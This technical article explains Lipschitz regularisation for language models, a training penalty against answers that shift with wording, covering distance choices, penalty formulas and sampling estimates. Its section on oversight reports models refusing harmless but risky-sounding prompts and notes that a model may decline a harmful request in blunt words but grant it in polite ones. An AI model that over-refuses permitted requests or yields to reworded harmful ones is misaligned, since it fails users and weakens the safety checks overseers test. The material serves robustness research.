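# Lipschitz regularisation of language model outputs: penalising sensitivity to changes of wording

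## What the penalty is for

Lipschitz regularisation trains a language model so that a small change in the meaning of a prompt produces only a small change in the output, and a change of wording alone produces little or none. It is named after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, whose condition on functions limits how fast the output can change as the input changes.

A language model can answer a question correctly in one wording and get it wrong in another. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, several wordings of a problem in which apples cost $3, oranges cost $5, and a shopper buys four apples and two oranges for a total of $22. The model answered correctly when asked for the total amount spent on the fruit at those prices, but incorrectly when asked to suppose the same prices and then say what the total would be if someone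 were to buy the same fruit.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are its output distribution, a term that also covers the probabilities of whole replies, built up token by token. Software then picks tokens from the distribution, either at random in proportion to their probabilities or, in deterministic decoding, by always taking the most likely one. The model represents each token as an embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. Whole sentences have embeddings too, and researchers often use the distance between two of them as a rough measure of how much the sentences differ in meaning.

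Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, to lower a training loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the text it should have produced. A regulariser is an extra term in that loss that penalises some property other than error, such as very large weights. The smoothness penalty is a regulariser that penalises sensitivity. It grows when two outputs differ more than the difference in meaning between their prompts warrants. It must be used alongside the ordinary loss, because a model that gave the same reply to every prompt would have no sensitivity but would be useless.

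### The Lipschitz condition

A function f meets the Lipschitz condition if, for some fixed number K, the outputs for any two inputs are at most K times as far apart as the inputs: |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ K·|u − v|. The smallest K that works is the Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable function of one variable, it is the steepest slope. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this in a more general form.

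The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is steepest at x = 0, where the slope is 1/4, so its Lipschitz constant K is 1/4 (Luo and colleagues note that earlier work had put it at 1). Two inputs that are 0.4 apart therefore never give outputs more than 0.1 apart. Going from −0.2 to 0.2 comes close to that limit, raising the output from 0.450 to 0.550, while going from 3.0 to 3.4 raises it only from 0.953 to 0.968. The steepest point sets the constant, and most of the curve is flatter. Multiplying the input by 100 before applying the sigmoid raises the constant to 25, and a step from −0.02 to 0.02 then raises the output from 0.12 to 0.88. A function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant, because no K is large enough.

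Prompts are not numbers, so applying the Lipschitz condition to text requires choosing a semantic distance between prompts and a distance between output distributions. The choice of semantic distance matters a good deal because it determines which of two requirements the condition imposes.

Invariance means that changing the wording of an input without changing its meaning has no effect on the output. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, write this as f(x) = f(T(x)), where T is any rewording that preserves meaning. Smoothness means that a small change of meaning has at most a small effect. A model can have either property without the other. It might give one answer to every paraphrase of a question about a 400 mg dose and the opposite answer to every paraphrase of the same question about 410 mg, which would make it invariant but not smooth. Another model's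 probabilities might shift by a percentage point whenever the wording changes. That model is not invariant, but it can still be smooth, and the shifts do little harm. The Lipschitz condition limits the change in output to K times the semantic distance between inputs. If that distance is zero for exact paraphrases, the condition guarantees invariance. If the distance is computed from embeddings, paraphrases usually lie a little way apart, so the condition allows their outputs to differ somewhat.

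The penalty seems to have no single founding paper, which may be why the two demands are so often confused. The Lipschitz condition came from research on robustness, and Luo and colleagues describe even that literature as scattered. Fairness researchers used the same inequality to express the idea that similar people should receive similar decisions. Consistency training, a newer line of work on language models, trains a model to behave similarly on related prompts, often without using a Lipschitz constant.

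### How much wording matters now

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that trivial formatting changes could change accuracy by up to 76 points, a figure that Faghih and colleagues cite. Open-ended replies also varied with wording. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, gave Llama-2-13b-chat, a model from 2023, a hundred requests with ten paraphrases each. A separate scoring model could rate the best reply to a request twice as high as the worst.

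Part of the early alarm about prompt sensitivity arose from how answers were marked. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks under twelve prompt templates. With rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When another language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. But when they had people mark the answers to 300 questions under all twelve templates, all twelve answers got the same mark for only 73% of the questions. The templates also varied only the instructions around each question, not the question itself.

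So an average can hold steady while individual answers do not, and this is the gap that Faghih and colleagues set out to measure. They took questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased each question, and two automatic checks threw out paraphrases whose meaning had shifted. Five people then looked at about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed with the pipeline on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. Thirteen models answered every version under deterministic decoding, which leaves chance sampling out of the explanation. A selection of the results:

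| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority result over all wordings | Questions where the two results differ | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 62.4% | 13.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

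In the first row, the result changes for one question in seven, but accuracy barely moves because the gains and losses cancel. Across all the models and benchmarks, up to 23% of questions changed in this way, and up to 47% had mixed results.

Those top figures need careful reading, because the two factual benchmarks graded replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a change. Qwen3-1.7B has mixed results on 47% of SimpleQA questions but gets only about 1% of them right, so nearly all of those changes must be between answering wrongly and declining to answer. Stricter checking of the paraphrases also matters more for strong models than for weak ones. When Faghih and colleagues required GPT-5 to agree that each GSM8K paraphrase was equivalent, GPT-4.1's rate of changed results fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, while GPT-3.5's stayed just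 under 13%. Some of GPT-4.1's apparent instability was therefore probably due to faulty paraphrases. The newest models in the study are GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family, so it remains unclear how far the leading models of 2026 share the problem.

Thakur and colleagues apply a harsher standard, under which a model gets credit for a problem only if it answers every rewording correctly. They tested eight open models with an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 scores 93.4% on GSM8K in the original wording and 38.2% under this standard. Small losses on each rewording can produce a large drop. A model that independently lost one in twenty of its right answers at each rewording would keep only 36% of them after twenty rewordings. Only language models checked that the rewordings kept their meaning, and when Thakur and colleagues used other models for the writing, checking and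 marking, the average share of problems lost to at least one rewording fell from 46% to about 35%.

In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) claim that sensitivity to wording does not go away as models grow. They gave seven models 19 science problems in eight versions each and rated between 27.0% and 79.6% of each model's responses stable. The smaller of two Qwen3 models scored highest, but their table supports the claim only in part, since the larger model was more stable in both of the other families where they compare sizes. "Stable" here means that the reply's embedding stayed about equally close to that of a reference solution, which does not guarantee that the answer stayed the same. They also ran each version only once, with random sampling, and one of the eight versions deliberately altered the meaning as a stress test. Faghih and colleagues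 used far more questions and found the opposite within Qwen3. From 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more consistent, as were models that reason at length before answering, though neither size nor reasoning removes the effect.

Overall rates tend to stay the same under rewording even when individual answers change, and two papers from October 2026 are consistent with this. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrase made no detectable difference to the accuracy of four systems that answer questions about pathology slides, yet it changed between 8% and 23% of their answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable shift in the behaviour of four models across 262 paraphrased decision problems, but this result concerns overall rates and doesn't rule out changes in individual answers.

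One more qualification matters for a penalty on output distributions, because these studies mostly record final answers. Under deterministic decoding, a shift from 51% to 49% in the probability of one token can flip an answer, so a flip is not proof of a large move in the distribution. Near-ties are unlikely to be the whole story, though. Thakur and colleagues found that rewording still broke 18.5% of the right answers to which a model had given its highest confidence, an average of at least 0.95 per token. (An average can hide a single doubtful token early in a chain of reasoning, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

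### Why an overseer would want smoothness

Testers can try only a finite list of prompts before a model's release, and users will type others. Unless behaviour is known to carry over from one wording to another, a passed test is evidence of little beyond the model's behaviour on the prompts tested. A known Lipschitz constant K would limit the distance between two output distributions to at most K times the semantic distance between their prompts. Suppose K = 1 and the distance between output distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one event. If a model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.99, it must then refuse any rewording at a semantic distance of 0.05 with probability at least 0.94. This inference requires a K that holds for every pair of prompts, and a good average over sampled pairs is not enough.

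Sensitivity to wording matters most in refusals, because a refusal should depend on what the user is trying to do. A model that declines a harmful request in blunt words but grants it in polite ones is responding to vocabulary rather than intent. Models can also refuse harmless requests that sound risky, which is a nuisance to ordinary users. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tried to measure this in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, using about 10,000 harmless but risky-sounding prompts made by rewording 2,000 originals. Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B refused almost identical shares, 4.65% and 4.66%. Anonto and colleagues then compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. By their score, 41% of Mistral's refusals were seriously inconsistent with those neighbours, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. These numbers are rough, because they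 counted a rewording as keeping its intent at an embedding similarity of 0.60, where identical sentences score 1, and identified refusals by keywords such as "sorry". Guard models, which screen prompts and replies for another model, also change their verdicts on paraphrases.

Another reason for the penalty is fairness. Faghih and colleagues point out that people phrase things differently depending on their dialect, background and command of the language, so a model that is sensitive to wording serves some of them worse for no good reason.

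A more speculative motive is to find out what a model means, as opposed to what it says. A forum post, *Alignment from equivariance II*, proposes testing this by asking a model in English whether one should do a particular thing, having the same model translate the question into German, and asking again. If the answers match, as "yes" and "ja" do, the model is language-equivariant on that question. The author hopes that a collection of such questions would reveal a view that doesn't depend on phrasing. For longer answers, the model itself judges whether its English and German replies are fair translations of each other. The author leaves open how common such agreement will be.

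The proposal tests for invariance, using translation as the rewording. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because a model that says yes to everything would pass, and so might one that translates badly and then approves its own translation. But disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a translation changes the phrasing along with the language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two effects for a political questionnaire. Models' placements differed between languages, and the differences persisted when the researchers paraphrased the questions. But paraphrasing the English version alone moved the economic score of four models by between 0.9 and 2.5 points, on a scale from −10 to 10. It would therefore be worth running the test on pairs of English paraphrases first, to see how much disagreement wording produces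 by itself.

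## Writing the penalty as a formula

The training objective adds the smoothness penalty to the ordinary training loss, here called the task loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The penalty compares the model's output distributions for two prompts, x and x′. These are p(·|x) and p(·|x′), where the dot stands for every possible output. Computing the penalty takes a distance D between output distributions and a semantic distance d between prompts. The trainer may also set a limit L, and a pair of prompts keeps within it when

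D(p(·|x), p(·|x′)) ≤ L × d(x, x′)

This is the Lipschitz condition with K replaced by L, a target the trainer chooses. K is a property of the function the model actually computes, so a model trained with L = 5 can easily end up with a K far above 5.

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. With λ = 1, a penalty of 0.45 raises the total loss by as much as a fall in that probability from 0.90 to 0.57.

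### From similar people to similar prompts

The inequality with probability distributions on its left-hand side comes from research on discrimination. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) considered a classifier that gives each person a distribution over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of a loan. They required that the outcome distributions of any two people be no further apart than the people themselves: D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), where Mx is the distribution for person x. There is no L because d already includes the scale. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the lender approves one with probability 0.7, it must approve the other with probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Replacing people with prompts and loan decisions with replies gives the condition for a language model. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) writes the same rule with an explicit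 constant in front of d and calls it a rather strong requirement.

Dwork and colleagues made the rule a hard constraint. For a finite list of people, they used linear programming to find the outcome probabilities for each person that minimise the decision-maker's loss while every pair obeys the rule. This doesn't work for a language model, because the list of possible prompts is endless and the probabilities all come from the same weights, so nobody can set them one prompt at a time. A penalty is a practical substitute, but it is weaker because it lets a pair break the rule when doing so lowers the task loss enough.

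One of their observations does carry over. Any further processing of the outcomes preserves the guarantee. The total variation (TV) distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. If the reply distributions for two prompts differ by at most 0.1 in TV, then the chance of a refusal also differs by at most 0.1, whichever program is used to classify replies as refusals.

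A decade later Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP* (short for "cheap Lipschitz training"), used the Lipschitz constant itself as the penalty when training image classifiers. Their penalty is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. Computing it exactly is intractable for a neural network, so they approximate it on a finite set of pairs. Before each training step they nudge both images in every pair in the direction that raises the pair's ratio, which keeps moving the pairs towards inputs where the classifier is most sensitive. They then adjust the weights to reduce the task loss plus λ times the largest ratio in the set.

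The same paper proves that as λ grows without limit, the solution approaches a network that gives the same output for every input. It also proves that if the network can fit the training data perfectly, the solution approaches the perfect fit with the smallest Lipschitz constant as λ shrinks towards zero. The training procedure adjusts λ automatically, raising it while training accuracy is above a target and lowering it otherwise. The final value depends heavily on the target. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, λ ended at 0.01 for a target of 95% and at 3.91 for a target of 90%.

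With the 90% target, the network classified 36.2% of digits correctly after an attacker had altered the pixels to mislead it, compared with 25.3% for ordinary training. Its accuracy on unaltered test digits was also slightly higher. With the 95% target, the penalty was too light to help, and accuracy under attack was 24.4%. On pictures of clothing, the 90% target raised accuracy under attack from 1.9% to 13.0%, but accuracy on unaltered test pictures fell by about three points and the network became slightly less robust to random noise.

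A token can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can, but a search through paraphrases can serve a similar purpose. In *Beyond Magic Words*, Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025) have a language model write variants of an instruction, test each one, and keep the variant with the highest loss. They use this search to select instructions that still work when reworded, and they leave the model's weights unchanged. Their objective is the worst task loss in the neighbourhood of the instruction, so it requires known correct answers, which a smoothness penalty does not. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every variant would do badly on their objective but incur no smoothness penalty.

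### Worst ratio, average ratio and hinge

With many pairs to hand, a trainer has to turn them into a single number. There are three common ways to do it:

- **Worst ratio:** the largest value of D/d over all pairs.
- **Average ratio:** the mean of D/d.
- **Hinge:** the mean of max(0, D − L·d), which is zero for every pair within the limit and otherwise equals the excess.

The largest ratio over all possible pairs is the Lipschitz constant, so the largest ratio over a finite set is only a lower bound on it. Penalising the largest ratio also makes training depend on one pair at a time, which is risky when a program wrote the paraphrases. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, its ratio will probably be large, and the whole penalty will then train the model to remove a difference between outputs that should be there.

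Averaging reduces the influence of a single pair with a high ratio, whether the pair or the model is at fault. Ninety-nine pairs with a ratio of 1 and one pair with a ratio of 100 have an average of 1.99. Penalising the average also keeps pushing down ratios that are already low, because the average reaches zero only when all the outputs are the same.

The hinge does not penalise those pairs. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, added a squared version, max(0, D² − L²d²), to the loss of small image classifiers. Squaring penalises large violations disproportionately more. For each training image they made one neighbour by adding random noise, and D was the distance between the two images' internal vectors. They set L to 0.032 and λ to 10. On MNIST, the best of the resulting classifiers kept about 53% accuracy under an attack that reduced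 the accuracy of every classifier trained without the hinge to nearly zero. With the simplest type of classifier, the hinge lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and by 8 points on a third set.

Even so, the hinge did not enforce its limit. After training, 25% of the sampled MNIST pairs and 95% of the CIFAR-10 pairs still exceeded it. The average ratio on MNIST was 0.028, below the limit of 0.032, so a low average does not rule out many violations. Khan and colleagues also found that the hinge had almost no effect when L was above about 0.7, because ordinary training already kept the ratios lower than that. It is therefore useful to measure a model's existing ratios before choosing L.

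A compromise between the worst case and the average is to require the ratio to stay under a limit for all but a small share of pairs. *Task Facet Learning* (Juneja, Jajoo and colleagues, 2024) used this probabilistic version only as a measurement, without a training penalty. It considered pairs of prompts within a set distance of each other and allowed 5% of them to exceed the limit. The resulting limit was below 1 for GPT-4 on three sets of questions, and higher for the older GPT-3.5. However, the output it measured was the model's accuracy over a whole set of questions. The studies of rewording found that accuracy can hold steady while many individual answers change, so a low limit on accuracy doesn't imply a low limit on output distributions. A penalty based on the same idea would ignore the worst 5% of pairs, which is sensible if those pairs are faulty paraphrases but dangerous if they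 are the prompts on which the model really does misbehave.

### A paraphrase and a negation

Suppose a model is asked "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" and answers yes with probability 0.90 and no with probability 0.10. A paraphrase, "Is Australia's capital Canberra?", gets 0.70 and 0.30. A third wording, "Is it true that Canberra is not the capital of Australia?", gets 0.05 and 0.95. The model handles the negation well, but on the paraphrase it moves 0.20 of the probability from the right answer to the wrong one, even though the question means the same thing.

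Now suppose that d comes from embeddings, which put the paraphrase at a distance of 0.05 from the original and the negation at 0.08. These numbers are invented, but embeddings often place a sentence close to its negation. For the paraphrase pair, TV is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and the ratio is 0.20/0.05 = 4. For the negation pair, TV is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and the ratio is 0.85/0.08, or about 10.6.

With L = 5, the outputs for the paraphrase pair may differ by up to 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 without penalty. They differ by 0.20, so the hinge is zero. The outputs for the negation pair may differ by up to 5 × 0.08 = 0.40. They differ by 0.85, so the hinge is 0.45. Training would therefore not correct the real fault, which is the difference between the paraphrases, and would push the model towards answering a question and its negation in the same way. The negation pair also has the worst ratio and accounts for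 most of the average ratio of 7.3.

No other value of L fixes this. The hinge is positive for the paraphrase pair only if L is below 4, and it is zero for the negation pair only if L is at least 10.6. To meet both conditions, d would have to put the negation more than 4.25 times as far away as the paraphrase, because 0.85 is 4.25 times 0.20, but in the example the negation is only 1.6 times as far away.

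The trainer can read 1/L as the smallest distance at which two prompts may get completely different answers. TV never exceeds 1, so the limit L × d has no effect once it reaches 1. With L = 5, this happens at a distance of 0.2.

### Distances between outputs

TV is one of several ways to compare output distributions. The table shows the values of the main ones for the two pairs, using natural logarithms. A true metric is a distance that is zero only for identical items, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one item to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

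| Output distance | Paraphrase pair | Negation pair | Maximum | True metric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (TV) | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1 | Yes |
| KL divergence, original to variant | 0.12 | 2.38 | None | No |
| KL divergence, variant to original | 0.15 | 1.99 | None | No |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.69 | No, but its square root is |
| Largest log-ratio | 1.10 | 2.89 | None | Yes |

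KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome and averages it, weighting by the first distribution. The result depends on which distribution comes first, as the table shows. It can also grow without limit when the second distribution gives almost no probability to an outcome that is likely under the first. KL divergence is convenient because, when the first distribution is a fixed target, minimising it is the same as ordinary training with the target's probabilities in place of a single right answer. Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry by taking the KL divergence of each distribution from the average of the two, then averaging the results.

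Dwork and colleagues propose the largest log-ratio as an alternative to TV, because TV has a maximum of 1 and the trainer must therefore fit the input distance to a scale from 0 to 1. The largest log-ratio depends only on the outcome whose probability changed by the largest factor, so it is much more sensitive than TV to changes in rare outputs. If a rewording raises the chance of a dangerous reply from 0.01% to 1%, TV is only about 0.01, but the log-ratio is 4.6. The drawback is that a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens and gives nearly all of them negligible probability. A harmless token that goes from one in a billion to one in ten million also has a log-ratio of 4.6.

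Fairness researchers have also used other distances. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) uses the Hellinger distance, a true metric based on the square roots of the probabilities, to check the rule of Dwork and colleagues on a small table of job applicants. It marks every pair of applicants whose predictions are further apart than the applicants themselves are.

A small KL divergence implies a small TV, because TV is at most √(KL/2). To guarantee a TV of at most 0.1, this bound requires a KL divergence of at most 0.02, and to guarantee 0.01 it requires 0.0002. If the limit on KL is proportional to d, the limit this bound gives on TV is therefore proportional to √d, not to d.

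Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, avoid the square root by making an assumption about logits, the raw scores that a model gives each word before turning them into probabilities. Their Lipschitz-logit assumption is that every logit is a function of the context's embedding with Lipschitz constant K, plus an error of at most ε. They needed a reason to expect similar contexts to have similar continuations, because they were borrowing statistics from words with similar embeddings to improve simple models that predict each word from the one before.

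If the embeddings of two contexts are a distance δ apart, each logit changes by at most Kδ + 2ε between them. Converting logits into probabilities involves dividing by a total whose logarithm also changes by at most Kδ + 2ε, so the log-probability of every word changes by at most 2Kδ + 4ε. KL divergence averages these changes, so it is also at most 2Kδ + 4ε, which proves the theorem. The largest log-ratio has the same limit, and TV is never greater than the largest log-ratio, so TV has a limit proportional to δ after all, apart from the error term.

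Balasundaram and colleagues point out that transformers, the design behind current language models, satisfy the assumption, because a transformer's last step multiplies the context's embedding by a vector for each word. K is then the length of the longest word vector. This result is limited because the embedding is the model's own final vector for the prompt, and the assumption allows a model to give two paraphrases very different final vectors. Balasundaram and colleagues also prove a version that starts from the embeddings of the individual words, for transformers whose inputs have bounded size. It compares two contexts position by position, so it suits a swapped word better than a rephrased sentence.

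Trainers must also decide how much of the output to compare. Everything in the table applies to both the next token and whole replies, but a divergence over whole replies has to be estimated by sampling because there are too many possible replies to enumerate. Comparing only next tokens takes less compute, and *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) offers some support for it. The paper plots shifts in the next-token distribution, measured by TV, against changes in the log-likelihood of the text that follows, and finds that the log-likelihood changes slowly. It also describes the effect of paraphrases on next-token probabilities as modest. But an overseer cares about the content of the text that follows, which log-likelihood doesn't measure, and even a modest shift can reverse a reply when the alternatives were almost equally probable.

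The remaining option is to generate a reply to each prompt, embed both replies, and measure the distance between the embeddings. This ignores differences in phrasing, which TV over exact wordings counts in full, so two replies that approve a request in different words should be close together. But the problem with negation in the inputs also applies to the outputs, so "it is safe" and "it is not safe" may be close together too. The distance is not a true metric on replies, since different texts can share an embedding. And if the model picks tokens at random, the same prompt can produce two different replies, so the measured output change can be above zero when the input change is zero.

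### Distances between prompts

Every output distance D in the table gives the negation pair a larger ratio than the paraphrase pair, so changing D can't fix the example. The choice of the input distance d matters more.

Wan and colleagues list three kinds of input distance for prompts: the number of token edits, the distance between embeddings, and membership of a family of permitted changes, such as rephrasings or shifts of style. The number of edits is the simplest to compute. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a version for sequences of equal length, the share of positions at which they differ. Counting words as tokens, "The drug is safe" is 0.25 away from "The drug is unsafe" and 0.75 away from "This medicine is harmless". This is a true metric on strings of text, but it is nearly useless as a measure of difference in meaning because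 it puts the opposite three times nearer than the paraphrase.

Long prompts make the problem worse, since changing one token in a thousand gives a distance of 0.001. The paper proves a continuity result under this distance for a class of transformers. If two prompts are similar enough and end in the same token, and the model predicts the next token of one with certainty, it should predict the same token for the other. These transformers therefore already have a kind of smoothness in edit distance, which is a defect when a single "not" reverses the question in a long prompt.

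Embedding distances handle synonyms much better. The usual choice is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and Juneja and colleagues also compared prompts by cosine. This distance is not a true metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. For embeddings at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the direct distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two steps through the middle add up to only 0.59. The straight-line distance between embeddings obeys the triangle inequality, but it can still be zero for two different prompts if they have the same embedding.

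If the distance between prompts fails the triangle inequality, the penalty can limit outputs more tightly than that distance implies. TV obeys the inequality, so the outputs at the two ends of a chain of prompts can differ by at most the sum of the limits on its steps. In the example with three angles, the direct limit would let the outputs at the two ends differ by up to 1 × L, but the limits on the two steps together already restrict the difference to 0.59 × L. The distance that limits the outputs is therefore the length of the shortest chain of prompts between the two ends, whatever distance the trainer chose.

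An embedding distance can also give different weights to different parts of a prompt. Wan and colleagues do this for instructions, learning a weight for each component from how much the loss rises when that component changes. A rule about the format of the answer might get a high weight and a friendly opening line a low one. These weights are meant for finding robust instructions and would be a mistake in a smoothness penalty. A component to which the model is too sensitive would get a high weight, which would increase the distance d and permit a larger change of output, so the penalty would be weaker where it is most needed.

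The third approach is to have a person or another model judge whether two prompts have the same meaning for the task at hand, and to set d to 0 if they do and 1 if they don't. This works on the two-pair example, where L = 1 gives a hinge of 0.20 for the paraphrase pair and 0 for the negation pair. But a distance with only two values can't represent degrees of difference. With L = 1, the outputs for any two prompts judged different may be as far apart as TV allows, so the penalty enforces only invariance between prompts judged to have the same meaning, not smoothness.

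Judgements of sameness can also fail to be transitive. A judge might accept that a question about a 400 mg dose means the same as one about 401 mg, and 401 the same as 402, and so on up to 800, but not that the 400 mg and 800 mg questions mean the same. A model that gave the same answer to every pair judged the same would have to give the same answer at 400 mg and 800 mg.

Fairness researchers met the same problem earlier. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) calls the rule of Dwork and colleagues appealing and asks what it means for two people to be similar, mentioning a human arbiter as one way to decide. Dwork and colleagues said that getting access to a suitable distance was one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and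 open to revision. The developer of a language model could similarly publish which changes of wording it treats as making no difference.

### Paraphrases at distance zero

If exact paraphrases are at distance zero, the condition requires them to have identical output distributions, however large L is. The condition still makes sense in this case, but the ratio D/d is undefined because d is zero. Dwork and colleagues note that their d need only be non-negative, symmetric and zero between any item and itself, so different items can also be at distance zero.

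Distances just above zero also cause problems. An output change of 0.02 gives a ratio of 2 at an input distance of 0.01 and a ratio of 20 at 0.001. At such small distances, the difference between embeddings may be mostly noise, yet these pairs can dominate both the worst ratio and the average ratio. The hinge avoids this problem because it uses subtraction instead of division.

The cleanest remedy is to take paraphrases out of the ratio and give them a separate invariance term, which consists of the output distance D without L. *reWordBench* (2025) describes such a term for reward models, which score replies so that other models can learn from the scores. The training data pairs each reply with an automatic paraphrase, and the loss includes an extra weighted term that encourages similar scores for the two. Reward models trained this way also became more robust to kinds of alteration other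 than paraphrase. For one of these, increasing the weight of the extra term increased robustness. In preliminary tests, paraphrasing the replies worked better than paraphrasing the prompts, which is a reason for caution in applying the result to a penalty on prompts. A reward model also outputs a single number, which is much easier to keep stable than a distribution over replies.

Requiring identical distributions may be too strict when the output is a whole reply. A user who writes informally may want an informal answer, and one who writes in German will usually want German. The facts should stay the same while the wording changes. The penalty can allow for this by comparing only the part that matters, such as whether the answer is yes or no, or whether the model refuses or complies.

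Another is to allow a tolerance τ, so that the hinge becomes max(0, D − L·d − τ). The 4ε in the theorem of Balasundaram and colleagues likewise permits some difference even between contexts with identical embeddings. Adding a small constant to every d has the same effect, with a tolerance of L times that constant. But tolerances accumulate. With τ = 0.02, a chain of fifty paraphrases, each within tolerance of the one before, can lead from a certain yes to a certain no.

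A trainer can combine the two terms:

total loss = task loss + α × (mean D over paraphrase pairs) + λ × (mean excess of D over L·d for all other pairs)

Here α is the weight of the invariance term. In the Canberra example, the paraphrase pair adds 0.20α. The negation pair adds nothing if its distance d is at least 0.85/L. With L = 5, that minimum is 0.17, about twice the pair's embedding distance.

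## Estimating the penalty from sampled paraphrases

Nobody can compute the penalty exactly, because it contains two sums with too many terms. The first is over prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, and no known method finds every string that paraphrases a given question. The second is over replies, because a divergence between two reply distributions has a term for every possible reply, and there are 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens. Trainers therefore estimate both sums from samples.

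For one training prompt x, the procedure is:

1. Have a paraphrasing model write k rewordings of x.
2. Discard the rewordings that change the meaning, using embedding similarity or another model as the judge.
3. Run the language model on x and on each remaining rewording, and record the probabilities it gives to each next token along some reply.
4. Compute a divergence between the probabilities for x and those for each rewording, and average the results.
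5. Multiply the average by the penalty's weight, add it to the task loss, and adjust the model to lower the total.

The estimated penalty is an average over the paraphrases that the generator tends to write and the filter accepts. A separate statistical analysis is needed to determine how much this average guarantees about other paraphrases.

The same steps work for the hinge on prompts with different meanings, but noisy estimates can make the hinge too large. Suppose two outputs differ by 0.20 and the limit is 0.25, so the true hinge is zero. If the estimated difference is 0.10 half the time and 0.30 the other half, the average hinge is 0.025, and training pushes the outputs together even though they were already within the limit.

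### Sampling replies

A model writes a reply one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply y is a product of next-token probabilities. The logarithm of a ratio of two such products is a sum:

log [p(y|x) / p(y|x′)] = Σₜ log [p(yₜ|x, y₍<t₎) / p(yₜ|x′, y₍<t₎)]

Here yₜ is the token at position t and y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it. The KL divergence between the two reply distributions is the average of the left-hand side over replies drawn from p(·|x). On the right-hand side, fix the tokens before position t and average over the next one. The result is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that position. This is the chain rule for KL divergence:

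KL(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′)) = average over y from p(·|x) of Σₜ KL(p(·|x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(·|x′, y₍<t₎))

The trainer can sample one reply to x, feed it to the model after both x and its paraphrase, and add up the next-token divergences. The estimate from a single reply is noisy but right on average.

In the Canberra example, the model answered "yes" with probability 0.90 to the original question and 0.70 to its paraphrase. Suppose that "yes" ends the reply and "no" is followed by another city's name. After "no", the model gives Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.5 each for the original, but 0.9 and 0.1 for the paraphrase. The KL divergence is 0.116 at the first token and 0.511 after "no". One in ten replies sampled from the original begins with "no", so the average total divergence per reply is 0.116 + 0.1 × 0.511 = 0.167. Computing the divergence directly from the three complete replies gives the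 same number.

Using fixed text from the dataset, usually the right answer, takes less computation. Here that answer is "yes", so the estimate is always 0.116, and the disagreement about Sydney and Melbourne never enters the penalty. With fixed text, the penalty measures agreement only on the prefixes that text contains. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) points out that supplying the right previous token at every step hides differences that would build up as the model wrote its own reply. A model can therefore look consistent on this measure and still generate different answers.

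The estimate also depends on which prompt the replies are sampled from. In the earlier example, where a rewording raises the chance of a dangerous reply from 0.01% to 1%, that reply will appear about once in 10,000 samples from the original prompt and about once in 100 from the rewording. The KL divergence is also nearly four times as large when the rewording's distribution is the first argument. A trainer worried about rewordings that unlock bad behaviour should therefore sample from the rewordings too.

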